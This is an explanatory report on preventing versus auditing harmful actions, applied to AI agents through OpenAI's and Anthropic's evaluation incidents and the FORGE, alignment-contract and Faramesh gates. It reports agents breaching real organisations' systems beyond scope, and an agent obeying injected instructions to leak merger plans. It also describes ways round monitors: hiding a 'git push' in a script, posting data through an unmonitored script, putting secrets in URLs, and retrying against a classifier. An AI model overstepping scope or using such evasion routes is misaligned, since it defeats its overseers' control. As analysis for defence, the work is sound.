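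OpenAI reports that a reviewer it offers in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. This reviewer checks certain tool calls before they run, so it could have refused them. But the test used records of past runs. In a live run, an agent might have responded to a refusal by trying something the reviewer missed.

OpenAI has also expanded the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It claims the current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such a warning satisfies Schwartau's inequality only if the team then stops the run, which the staff did not do on 27 June.

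At OpenAI, a run used to continue if nobody answered an alert. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. Continuing would then require somebody's decision, as it does with a gate, but pausing would not undo anything the agent did in the first half hour.

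### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, another AI developer, to review its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a "configuration error" had left the models with access to the open internet. The error therefore left open the gate that should have kept the tests away from real systems.

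Anthropic had transcripts of the runs all along. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

For the April incident, D was therefore at least twelve weeks, and almost all of that time passed before anyone started looking. The search took about a day. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that it covered 141,006 runs, six of which were affected. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the access either.

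A closed network connection would have kept the models away from the three organisations, even though all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. It is less clear whether a live monitor would have helped. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, so an alarm for hacking would also have gone off in thousands of harmless runs. To be useful, the monitor would have had to detect that a target was real before the model broke into it.

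## Audit and deterrence as a substitute for prevention

Anthropic's transcripts did nothing to keep its models out of real systems, because nobody read them for weeks. But a record can prevent harm before anyone reads it, if people act differently because they expect to be held accountable for what it shows. Several computer scientists have argued that, for much of what organisations protect, deterrence works well enough that many actions can be left ungated.

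### The case for letting people act first

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an early form of the idea, *compromise recording*, in which a mechanism reliably records a loss of information instead of preventing it. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet, so the next person to use it will discover the theft. If the papers contain a battle plan, the army can draw up a new one, and the stolen plan becomes worthless.

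They doubted that this would work well in computers. Someone who copies a file usually damages nothing, and a clever intruder can erase the system's own record of the copying.

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, concluded in *Computer Security in the Real World* that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention. He pointed out that most houses and shops are easy to break into, and that their locks keep out only casual intruders. They are secure enough because the police catch enough burglars to make burglary a poor living. Safe-deposit boxes offer much stronger protection, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for valuables they seldom need.

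Lampson also noticed that an employee with too little access can't work and complains at once, but nobody notices too much access until an audit or an obvious attack. In *Usable Security*, Lampson (2009) added that tight security usually leads first to paralysis and then to weak security.

Lampson's alternative is to deal only with parties one can punish, for example by fining them, firing them or excluding them from a community. If audits establish a chain of evidence, he wrote, "very permissive access control is OK". As he acknowledged, this scheme still has a gate, because it refuses anyone who isn't accountable. But after checking who someone is, it allows most of their actions without further checks.

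*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes similar software. In Povey's example, an employee with a deadline comes in early and finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings. The rules don't let her change them back, and the system administrator is away. Povey's *optimistic* access control lets her repair the settings, logs what she did, and allows the administrator to undo it later.

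The system still blocks actions that the administrator has classed as dangerous. Other questionable actions may run only if somebody has certified an operation that reverses them. This gate suits printer settings but, like rollback, does little about leaked customer records. Povey also assumed that users are generally trustworthy and rarely need to go beyond the rules.

For personal data, a gate may protect the wrong thing. *Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical mother, Alice, whose child has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins a support group. When an employer turns her down for a job, she suspects it found this activity and feared the cost of her family's health care.

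A gate on one website might not have helped Alice, because the employer could find or infer the same information elsewhere. She may also want other parents to know about her interest in the illness. The harm came from the employer's decision, so Weitzner and colleagues want rules on how people may use data and records of how they used it.

Weitzner and colleagues take as their model the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets credit bureaus collect a great deal of data but restricts its use. A lender that rejects somebody because of a credit report has to justify the decision with specific data from it, and the consumer can demand corrections. Weitzner and colleagues accept that some people will break such rules, as with most laws, and argue that perfect compliance is the wrong standard.

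Sometimes nobody can judge whether an access is justified until it has happened. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues give the example of copyright in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*. Under US law, a researcher may make a few copies of a journal article for her group without asking the author. But she has to read the article before she knows whether she wants copies and needs permission. A gate that demanded a justification before letting her read it would block lawful use.

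### When the expected penalty exceeds the gain

An audit cannot refuse anything, so it has to work through the subject's choice. According to Lampson, a criminal weighs what he would gain against the cost of punishment times the probability of being punished. If g is the gain, F the cost of the punishment and p its probability, the threat deters when:

p × F > g

Suppose one of the company's clerks can read any customer's record, and somebody offers her $200 for an address. A compliance officer reviews a random 2% of all reads and always recognises an improper one. If he catches her, she loses a job worth $20,000 to her. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $20,000, or $400, so selling the address doesn't pay.

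If the officer recognises only half of the improper reads he reviews, the expected penalty drops to $200. That no longer exceeds the gain, even though the company reviews as many reads as before.

The clerk might also sell in bulk. If she sells n addresses, the officer reviews at least one of those reads with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, but she can lose her job only once:

| Addresses sold | Gain | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty |
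|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 2% | $400 |
| 50 | $10,000 | 64% | about $12,700 |
| 80 | $16,000 | 80% | about $16,030 |
| 100 | $20,000 | 87% | about $17,300 |
| 200 | $40,000 | 98% | about $19,600 |

The sale becomes profitable for the clerk at 81 addresses. If she can earn more than $20,000 from the records, even a review of every read won't deter her. The company could keep the possible gain below the penalty by limiting how many records a clerk can open between reviews, but the audit would then need a gate to be effective.

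The calculation assumes that the company can trace the action to somebody it can punish. Lampson considered this the main obstacle on the internet, where attackers are hard to find. But a punishment doesn't always require a name. He suggested that a stranger who sends an email could attach a pledge of one dollar, which goes to charity if the recipient objects by clicking a link. A spammer who sends a million emails would then risk a million dollars without anyone learning who he is.

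Deterrence also requires the subject to care about the penalty. Feigenbaum and colleagues define punishment by comparing how well off the violator ends up with how well off he would have been without the violation and its consequences. A clerk who has already accepted another job may lose little by being fired. Lampson made an exception for national security, where the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attackers.

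Feigenbaum and colleagues count someone as accountable for a violation if there is any positive probability of punishment. A person can therefore be fully accountable and still have good reason to break the rule.

Finally, when deterrence fails, somebody has to be able to repair the harm, or the organisation has to be willing to bear it. Firing the clerk doesn't make a disclosed address private again. Deterrence also doesn't prevent mistakes, because a clerk fooled by an impostor doesn't think she is breaking a rule.

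### Whom to punish for an AI agent

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore "the unit of accountability". When an employee logs in, the principal usually stands for a person who can lose a job. An AI agent can also hold permissions, but the company cannot threaten it with the loss of a job as it can a clerk.

The definition that Feigenbaum and colleagues use requires the violator to be worse off, and it is unclear what that would mean for a language model. The threat of a penalty makes more sense for the people and companies behind the agent.

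Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a difficulty in finding the person behind an agent's action. A person may delegate a task to a planning agent, which passes it to a second agent, which uses a tool that calls a third. Existing policy engines reduce this chain to one member, typically the most recent caller. A log that does the same identifies only a program. Tallam's design checks each action against the whole chain of delegation. A log that kept the chain would let an auditor trace the action to the person who first delegated the task.

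An operator who expects to be penalized for an agent's leaks has a reason to gate the agent's access. The penalty then prevents leaks by changing what the operator builds, even if nothing can deter the agent.

### Emergency override in hospitals

Hospitals have tested, on a large scale, auditing access instead of refusing it. A gate can't determine whether a patient is dying, and refusing a doctor the patient's record could be fatal. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal, a practice called *breaking the glass* after the glass on a fire alarm. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* explains, the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

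Feigenbaum and colleagues expected doctors to rarely abuse such a mechanism, because anyone caught using it without an emergency would face legal and professional consequences. This deterrent depends on reviewers being able to recognize the abuse.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that made extensive use of access control overrides and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions.

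*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, gives rounded figures from a Norwegian study. Staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The review reports that 12,298 staff, or about 45% of users, did so.

Nobody could review that many accesses carefully. At five minutes each, 50,000 records would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two and a half years. In the deterrence formula, p is therefore close to zero for anyone whose access doesn't stand out, such as a nurse who looks up her neighbour and leaves the same kind of entry as thousands of colleagues doing their jobs.

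These figures don't show how many of the overrides were improper. Widespread snooping could produce them, but it seems more likely that the rules didn't match how hospital staff work. If a ward regularly treats patients whose records its nurses aren't allowed to open, the nurses will override the refusal every day. The gate then works much like SELinux's permissive mode, except that the nurses have to click once more to open the record.

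Some hospitals keep drugs in computer-controlled cabinets that normally don't release a drug until a pharmacist has checked the prescription, though nurses can override this in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses often override the check when nothing is urgent. The studies it covers attribute this to queues, poor training and confusion about which overrides the rules permit. One remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so that nurses have less reason to bypass the check.

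*Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes a trade-off in which too little access stops people from doing their jobs and too much makes breaches more likely. A hospital that finds routine overrides in its logs can permit those accesses outright. The remaining overrides may then be few enough to review.

### Promises about future conduct

A gate can check what has happened before an access, but some policies depend on what the recipient does afterwards. Suppose a company gives a courier a customer's address on condition that the courier deletes it within 90 days. The gate can't check that condition when the company sends the address, because the courier hasn't yet met or broken it.

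Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations*, separate the two kinds of condition. A *provision* concerns the past or present, such as whether the customer has consented. An *obligation* concerns the future. They also distinguish obligations by whether the mechanism that grants access can observe a violation:

| | The mechanism can observe compliance | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The obligation has a deadline** | Pay a fee within 30 days | Delete the data within 90 days |
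| **It continues indefinitely** | Request a fresh copy at least every 30 days | Do not distribute the data further |

If the courier copies the address into its own files, the copy never passes through the company's systems, so the company can neither observe nor prevent the copying.

Hilty and colleagues propose three ways to deal with such obligations. The company can reserve the right to investigate, require the courier to supply evidence such as an independent auditor's report, or let the courier use the data only inside software that restricts copying. The software is a gate, but the courier can still copy whatever leaves it, for example by photographing the screen.

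They work through the first approach for two government agencies. Agency A lends data to agency B, which must delete it within 90 days. They replace this obligation with one that A can carry out itself:

no deletion within 90 days ⟹ a penalty within the next 30 days

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before it receives the data, B agrees to an audit and to the penalty.
2. After 90 days, A decides whether to investigate. If it does, it asks an auditor to check whether B has deleted the data.
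3. The auditor reports a day later, and A penalises B if the data is still there.

The first step is a provision, so A can refuse to hand over the data until B agrees. The remaining steps are audit, although Hilty and colleagues use "enforcement" more broadly to include penalties after a violation.

B is penalized for every violation only if A investigates each time B breaks its promise and the auditor can detect the breach. Both assumptions are demanding, especially since the auditor has to rule out a copy on some forgotten disk. Hilty and colleagues note that random audits work only if the risk of a penalty deters B.

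The rule "do not distribute further" is even harder to audit. A company that gives a courier an address would have to audit everyone who could have received it from the courier, and it may not know who they are. If the company cannot tolerate redistribution, it has to withhold the address or arrange the delivery so that the courier doesn't need it.

### What makes a log usable as evidence

An audit can deter people only if its records can withstand a challenge from the accused. The standards body ASTM describes hospitals' access logs as support for disciplinary and legal action. It also holds that patients have a right to know who has looked at their information.

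The accused may claim that somebody altered the log. Povey's system therefore requires an append-only log, to which programs can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. Another technique is to attach a *hash* to each entry, a short value that a program computes from the entry and the hash before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H the hash function, then:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing entry 50 in a hash-chained log changes its hash and every later one. An intruder who controls the log could recompute them all, so the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. An auditor can then detect tampering by comparing the saved hash with the corresponding one in the log, but this doesn't prevent the tampering.

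A chain of hashes cannot reveal an entry that the system never wrote. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported a gap of this kind in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's documents for its employees. The log should have recorded the files Copilot used, but an entry could omit a file if the user asked Copilot to summarize it without linking to it. Microsoft fixed the fault that month.

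Without tampering with the log, an employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files she was allowed to open, and the company would have had no record of which ones. The fix cannot add the missing entries, so the lack of an entry from before the fix doesn't prove that a file went unread.

A complete log needs a recording point on every path, just as complete mediation needs a check on every path. Covering those paths is much of the work of building a gate, so an organisation that chooses complete logging to avoid gating may save less work than it expects.

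An auditor also needs to know what the gate decided. If the mail server's log records only that an email left at 10:01, the auditor can't tell whether the check approved the email by mistake or the email bypassed the check. The company has to correct the policy in the first case and close the path around the check in the second. In Lampson's model, the gate logs its decisions so that people can later find out what happened and why.

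Tallam distinguishes audit from logging on similar grounds. Software can write logs without anyone having considered what they might have to prove, whereas audit should produce evidence for auditors, regulators or incident investigators. In Tallam's design, one record links each decision to what the network, identity, device and data controls did to carry it out.

Tallam reports that in tests of the design's decision-making core, the evidence could be reconstructed in every trial and the tamper protection worked as designed. The tests covered the design's internal claims, but not the full system's performance on a live agent benchmark.

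More complete logs also create a privacy problem. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that nobody wants every mouse click recorded, yet it is unclear how anyone could prove compliance with a privacy policy without such a record. A log of who read a patient's diagnosis can reveal that the patient was treated. ASTM's standard therefore requires hospitals to disclose access to the audit log as well as to the patient's record.

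### What a gate gains from observation

Logs can help a company find paths that its gates don't cover. Suppose the mail check logs every email it permits, and the mail server logs every email it sends. If an email appears only in the server's log, it got out without passing the check, perhaps through a program with its own connection to the server. Comparing the logs may reveal a path that nobody had listed. This method can't find leaks by web post, because neither log records them.

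Logs can also provide a first draft of a policy. Feigenbaum and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon write complete rules for the use of personal data online. They suggested tracking how companies use the data, working out good practice from that in stages, and penalising clearly objectionable uses in the meantime. Røstad and Edsberg used a hospital's logs to study what its access rules needed to allow. SELinux administrators can use audit2allow, a program that turns logged denials into rules that would permit the denied accesses.

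People sometimes do things they shouldn't be allowed to do. A month of logs might show the company's agent writing to 40 outside addresses, 39 belonging to customers and one to an impostor. A policy drafted to allow only the actions in those logs would let the agent keep writing to the impostor. It would also block a safety recall if none had happened that month. Somebody still has to review the draft and decide which actions the company wants to allow.

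### How standards and laws divide the work

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, puts enforcement and audit in separate families. In the access control (AC) family, AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved authorisations, and AC-25 describes a reference monitor in almost the same words Anderson used. The audit (AU) family covers which events to log, what each record must contain, who reviews the records and how to protect them from alteration.

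Satisfying the AU controls does not satisfy AC-3. NIST does allow the two to be combined through an optional addition to AC-3 for audited overrides, which resembles breaking the glass. NIST's standard selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all include AC-3, but none includes AC-25, so an organisation can follow even the strictest selection without having a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

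Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and halt them with a stop button or similar control. A system can meet both requirements even if its actions take effect without prior approval.

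These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 14 does contain one gate, which applies to high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate.

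## Gating the actions of AI agents

A language model only produces text. Before the customer-service agent's 10:01 email can reach a stranger, other programs have to turn that text into an action:

1. The model writes text that contains a tool call, with the name of the mail tool, the recipient and the message.
2. The *agent software*, which runs the model, finds the call in the text and passes it to the tool.
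3. The *tool server*, the program behind the tool, turns the call into a request to the mail server.
4. The operating system opens the connection that the tool server asks for.
5. The network carries the message.
6. The mail server accepts the message for delivery, and after that nobody can refuse it.

The company could put a gate at any step after the first:

| Where the gate stands | What it can check | What it misses |
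|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Every tool call, with the conversation that led to it | Whatever a permitted script does once it runs |
| Tool server | Every call to that tool, from any agent | Other tools and scripts |
| Operating system | The files, programs and connections of every process on the machine | The meaning of encrypted messages |
| Network | The destination of everything that leaves | The meaning of encrypted messages, and why the agent sent them |
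| The resource itself, such as the mail server | Every request to that resource, whoever sends it | Requests to other resources |

Suppose the company gates every tool call in the agent software. The agent asks to run `summary.py`, a script it wrote a minute earlier, and the gate permits the call because the agent's work often involves scripts. The script then posts the customer's address to a web page. The model never issues a second tool call, so the gate has nothing to check. In Basin and colleagues' terms, this gate can control *run* but cannot even observe *post*.

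Having the gate read the script first would not be fully reliable, because no gate can predict from code what every script will do. The company would do better to block the post at the operating system or the network, because the script has to go through both.

These lower gates have less information about each action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers an agent that may fetch a client's web pages but may not submit anything to them. A gate in the operating system can identify the machine the agent connects to, but encryption hides whether the agent is fetching a page or submitting a form. The paper therefore puts the gate where it can read the request before it is encrypted, for example in the tool or in a *proxy*, a program that relays the agent's web traffic. A company that relies on a proxy must also block every connection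 that bypasses it.

### FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a reference monitor that decides on each action based on what may have influenced it. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it.

The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. The company could write its policy like this:

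```
FromRecord(e) :- RecordRead(e).
FromRecord(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromRecord(d).
Deny(a)       :- Leaves(a), FromRecord(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event comes from a record if it is a read or depends on another event that comes from a record. FORGE denies any action that comes from a record and would leave the company.

When an agent attempts an action, FORGE goes through four steps:

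1. It suspends the action and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the monitor's copy of the graph contains everything that message depends on.
3. It collects facts about the action, the requester's identity and the graph.
4. It applies the rules. If they yield "deny", FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If they yield only "allow", the action runs. If they yield neither, a default applies.

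With a finite set of facts, Datalog's rules always produce an answer, so the gate cannot get stuck on an undecidable question.

The rule above might still block the email about the office lunch, as "nothing may leave after a read" would. FORGE assumes that whatever the model writes depends on everything in the conversation it received, so it will refuse the lunch email if that conversation contains a customer's record. The rule is more precise than the simpler one when the read and the email belong to separate conversations. It also covers an agent that reads a record and messages the address to a second agent, because the graph connects the two.

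FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the facts the monitor uses are accurate. An extra edge in the graph can only make FORGE refuse more actions, but a missing edge may lead it to allow an action it should refuse.

FORGE intercepts the tool calls of several agent frameworks and the web requests that an agent's code makes through two common Python libraries, so it would intercept a post from a tool that uses either library. Palumbo and colleagues state that it doesn't cover code that opens a network connection directly. FORGE would also not intercept the post if `summary.py` started a separate program to post the address.

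A similar gap affects one demonstration of FORGE, in which a coding agent may not publish its code until automatic scanners have checked every recent edit. The agent wrote a search feature with a security flaw and tried to publish it with `git push`. FORGE blocked the push. The agent then ran a scanner, which found the flaw, and repaired it.

Palumbo and colleagues say that prompt injection can't get around these rules, because the rules depend on the order of edits and scans rather than on what anyone writes. But the gate recognises an attempt to publish by looking for "git push" in the command. An agent could save those words in a file called `release.sh` and run the file, and the gate would not recognise the push. A gate on the remote repository that refused unscanned code would stop both direct pushes and those run from a script.

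Four sets of experiments tested FORGE. In the smallest, a document contained instructions for an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent instructed in its prompt not to leak secrets sent the plans in all five trials, while FORGE blocked the email every time. In another, a group of agents had to get approval before querying a US government drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. The agents' answers were correct in every run, with or without FORGE.

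The third set used simulated airline and retail customers. The agents had the company's rules in their prompts throughout, and FORGE enforced a Datalog version of them. With FORGE, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A refusal can help by catching a mistake that the agent can still correct. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

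The fourth set used AgentDojo, the prompt-injection tests on which Hempel and colleagues also tried Kairos. Every agent in this comparison received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Defence added to the reminder | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model chooses which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
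| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and where details such as the recipient came from. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successful were tool calls that FORGE had blocked. Excluding those, the rates drop to 0.3% and 0.2%, and the attacks that are left involve the agent's written reply, which FORGE didn't check in these tests.

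### Alignment contracts

David and colleagues state the conditions for such a guarantee as the assumptions of a theorem. Their agents test security by attacking a client's systems, so the gate has to permit those attacks and block the same attacks on anyone else's systems. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations lacked this protection.

The policy is an *alignment contract*, C. After the trace τ, with events e₁ to eₙ, the monitor admits the next event e only if:

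- its target is in scope;
- the contract allows this kind of effect;
- the contract doesn't also forbid it;
- it stays within every budget;
- any disclosure it declares goes to a permitted recipient.

For each resource r with budget B(r), the fourth condition is:

costᵣ(e) + costᵣ(e₁) + … + costᵣ(eₙ) ≤ B(r)

In their example, an agent may fetch pages from any subdomain of example.com, up to 10,000 requests in total, and may report only to its operator's dashboard. One page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor permits the request for the first page but blocks the redirect because the new address is out of scope. It would block the redirect whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions.

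Let P be the sequence of events an agent proposes, and Run_C(P) the part the monitor lets through. The theorem states that, for every finite P:

Run_C(P) ⊨ C

Every trace the monitor allows therefore satisfies the contract. The proof starts with the empty trace, which breaks no rule. Each time the agent proposes an event, the monitor either refuses it, leaving the trace unchanged, or adds it to the trace because it has passed all five checks. David and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

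The theorem holds whatever the agent's motives, but it applies to a real system only under the *Effect Observability Assumption*. In the paper's example, this means that every effect is a network, file or program event, and that the monitor checks it before it happens. Lean cannot establish whether a company's installation meets that assumption.

The theorem no longer applies if an agent acquires a tool that can cause effects missing from the monitor's trace. The company's web script is such a tool if the monitor covers only the mail tool. David and colleagues list others that load code into the operating system's kernel, control hardware directly, or communicate through a channel outside the monitor. They propose running new tools in a sandbox that sends every relevant effect through the monitor.

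The monitor misses information even when nothing bypasses it. Its network events record a request's destination, method and size, but not its content or the rest of the web address after the site's name. An agent could put a password into the address of a page on an in-scope site, and the monitor would treat the request as an ordinary fetch. This matters because the threat model assumes an attacker may control that site.

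The disclosure condition may not help, because it covers only disclosures that the tool or the monitor's software identifies. If the company's mail tool doesn't label an email as containing customer data, the email passes.

David and colleagues did not test the contracts with agents, so it is unclear how much useful work a strict contract would prevent.

### Faramesh

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that issues permits. Fatmi works at Faramesh Labs, which develops the system. It first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that "deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls with that meaning all become the same action, A. The gate then computes:

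decision = Eval(A, P, S)

P is the set of policies and S is the state of the system, such as how much of its budget the agent has spent. The decision is permit, defer or deny, and the same inputs always give the same decision. Faramesh doesn't require a particular policy language.

If the gate permits an action, it issues a signed permit valid only for that action, and the tool won't run without it. If the gate crashes or loses its connection, no permit arrives and the action doesn't run. A script that skips the agent software still lacks a permit, so it can't use the company's mail tool. But an outside website doesn't check for the company's permits, so the script can still post there unless the company also controls the connection. Fatmi assumes that whatever carries out an action follows the gate's decisions.

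The tests ran simulated requests on a single computer. The gate took 2.24 milliseconds for a typical decision and less than 10 milliseconds for 95% of decisions. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different action. When the test sent a million copies of one request, the action never ran twice.

Fatmi calls the boundary "non-bypassable", but this is a requirement of the design, since any installation with a way around the gate does not conform to it. The tests also report an "executor coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, where:

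coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid permit ÷ attempted executions)

Taken literally, this means that 7 of every 10,000 attempts ran without a permit, or about five a minute at the reported rate of 7,800 actions a minute. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced. If the tools rejected those requests, the requests should not count as executions, and the figure doesn't measure coverage. If the tools ran them, the boundary failed. All the direct attacks failed, which suggests that the tools rejected these requests too.

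Fatmi also argues that observability tools cannot authorise actions. This is right, but largely because Fatmi defines these tools as ones that operate after an action has started or finished. The category includes devices that cut off an agent when it spends too much, which, like a kill switch, can still block the next purchase.

An earlier verdict wouldn't prevent an action by itself either. Faramesh's *shadow mode*, like SELinux's permissive mode, records each decision without enforcing it. Fatmi gives a better reason elsewhere in the paper, which is that monitoring tools do not make execution depend on authorisation. This reason covers both alerts that come too late and early verdicts that are not enforced.

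### Deciding well at the gate

A gate that covers every path can still enforce a bad policy. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE enforced two policies with the same machinery, but the agent completed almost twice as many harmless tasks under the provenance policy as under the other.

Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and engineers can check them for contradictions before using them. But a rule may test something slightly different from what its author meant. For example, the airline policy for FORGE requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. The rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation. If a customer confirms one change, the rule will also let the agent make another the customer never agreed to.

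Some policies depend on what a message means, which a fixed rule can't easily test, so FORGE's rules can call a language model. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks another agent whether Alex is free this week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments and dinner with Alex's parents. A language model classifies these as private reasons, so FORGE blocks the reply, and the agent's second reply gives only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a check can miss a cleverly worded reply and that its error rate under attack is an open question.

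Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reviews studies of such classifiers. In WebGuard, leading models recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites unless they had specialised safeguards. Newer models may do better, but persistence makes even a modest error rate dangerous. If a classifier catches 60% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five attempts gets at least one through with a probability of:

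1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

In practice the errors won't be independent, and an attacker who learns why the gate refused one version can adjust the next one. ToolSafe, another system in Koch's review, reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, which is worthwhile but still leaves about a third of them.

A person may know facts that aren't available to a rule or a classifier, such as whether a customer has really changed address. Koch recommends sending a decision to a person by default if it is ambiguous, could have a large impact, or isn't settled by a precise rule. Koch's main example is an agent that buys supplies for a company and needs approval for any purchase above €5,000.

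The more often people have to approve something, the less carefully they are likely to do it. Suppose the customer-service agent sends 500 emails a day and a clerk spends 20 seconds checking each one. That takes almost three hours, and nearly every email will be harmless, so the clerk may start clicking "approve" without reading. The hospital staff who routinely overrode access controls show a similar risk, although they were authorising their own access. The person who approves an agent's actions often also wants the task finished.

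Careful approvers also need to know what they are approving. They can't tell from a request to run `summary.py` that the script will post an address on the web. The company could instead ask for approval at the network gate, where the request can at least include the website's name. Each approval should also cover only one action. Faramesh's permits work this way, so a clerk's approval of one email can't release a different one.

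These methods can work together if the company decides which one takes precedence. David and colleagues put a rule-based gate behind a classifier that can refuse suspicious requests or refer them to a person. An attacker who fools the classifier still can't reach a target outside the contract. If the classifier could overrule the gate, that guarantee would fail whenever the classifier wrongly allowed such a request.

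### What gating costs

A rule-based gate adds very little delay by itself. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond on the airline tasks, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In the test with the merger plans, a run took 5.3 seconds on average without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it, partly because the agent had to call the model again after refusals. A gate that waits for a person's approval could add hours.

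A gate can do more harm by refusing legitimate actions than by delaying them. On AgentDojo, even the better of FORGE's two policies reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop of about a quarter. Faramesh's protection against duplicates has a similar risk. If a customer deliberately places the same order twice, the gate may treat the second as a copy of the first unless the policy allows repeats.

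A gate that blocks every action when it fails also creates a new point of failure. If the mail gate goes down for an hour, no customer gets an email. Blocking email may be the right choice to protect customer data, but the company has to plan for these outages.

Someone also has to maintain the policy. The airline policy for FORGE has several dozen rules, many of which name particular tools, so adding or renaming a tool may require a new rule. To use the code-scanning policy with a different coding agent, engineers would have to list every way that agent can edit or publish code. With alignment contracts, the monitor blocks any files a web page needs from other sites unless the operator has authorised those sites in advance.

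A language model can save some of this work by translating a written policy into Datalog. But Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a condition or add one. People therefore have to check the translation, since FORGE will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one.

These drawbacks affect security as well as convenience. Koch expects people to bypass controls that make a system too hard to use, as the IT department did when it exempted the nightly report from the company's mail check.

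### When monitoring is the better choice

Koch proposes six criteria for deciding whether to control an action as it happens or review it later:

| | Favours a gate | Favours later review |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing of harm** | The company must prevent the harm before the action runs | People can judge the harm only afterwards |
| **Available facts** | The gate can get them in advance | They are missing or emerge later |
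| **The rule** | It is precise | It needs interpretation |
| **Judgement** | Little social or ethical judgement | A great deal |
| **Reversibility** | Mistakes are hard to undo | Somebody can correct them |
| **Evidence** | Records clearly show what the control did | Records are ambiguous |

In Koch's purchasing example, the agent may order only from approved suppliers. This rule belongs at a gate, which can look up the supplier before the order goes out. The company also wants the agent to rank suppliers fairly. No simple test of a single ranking can show that it is fair, so Koch leaves fairness to the design of the ranking method, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

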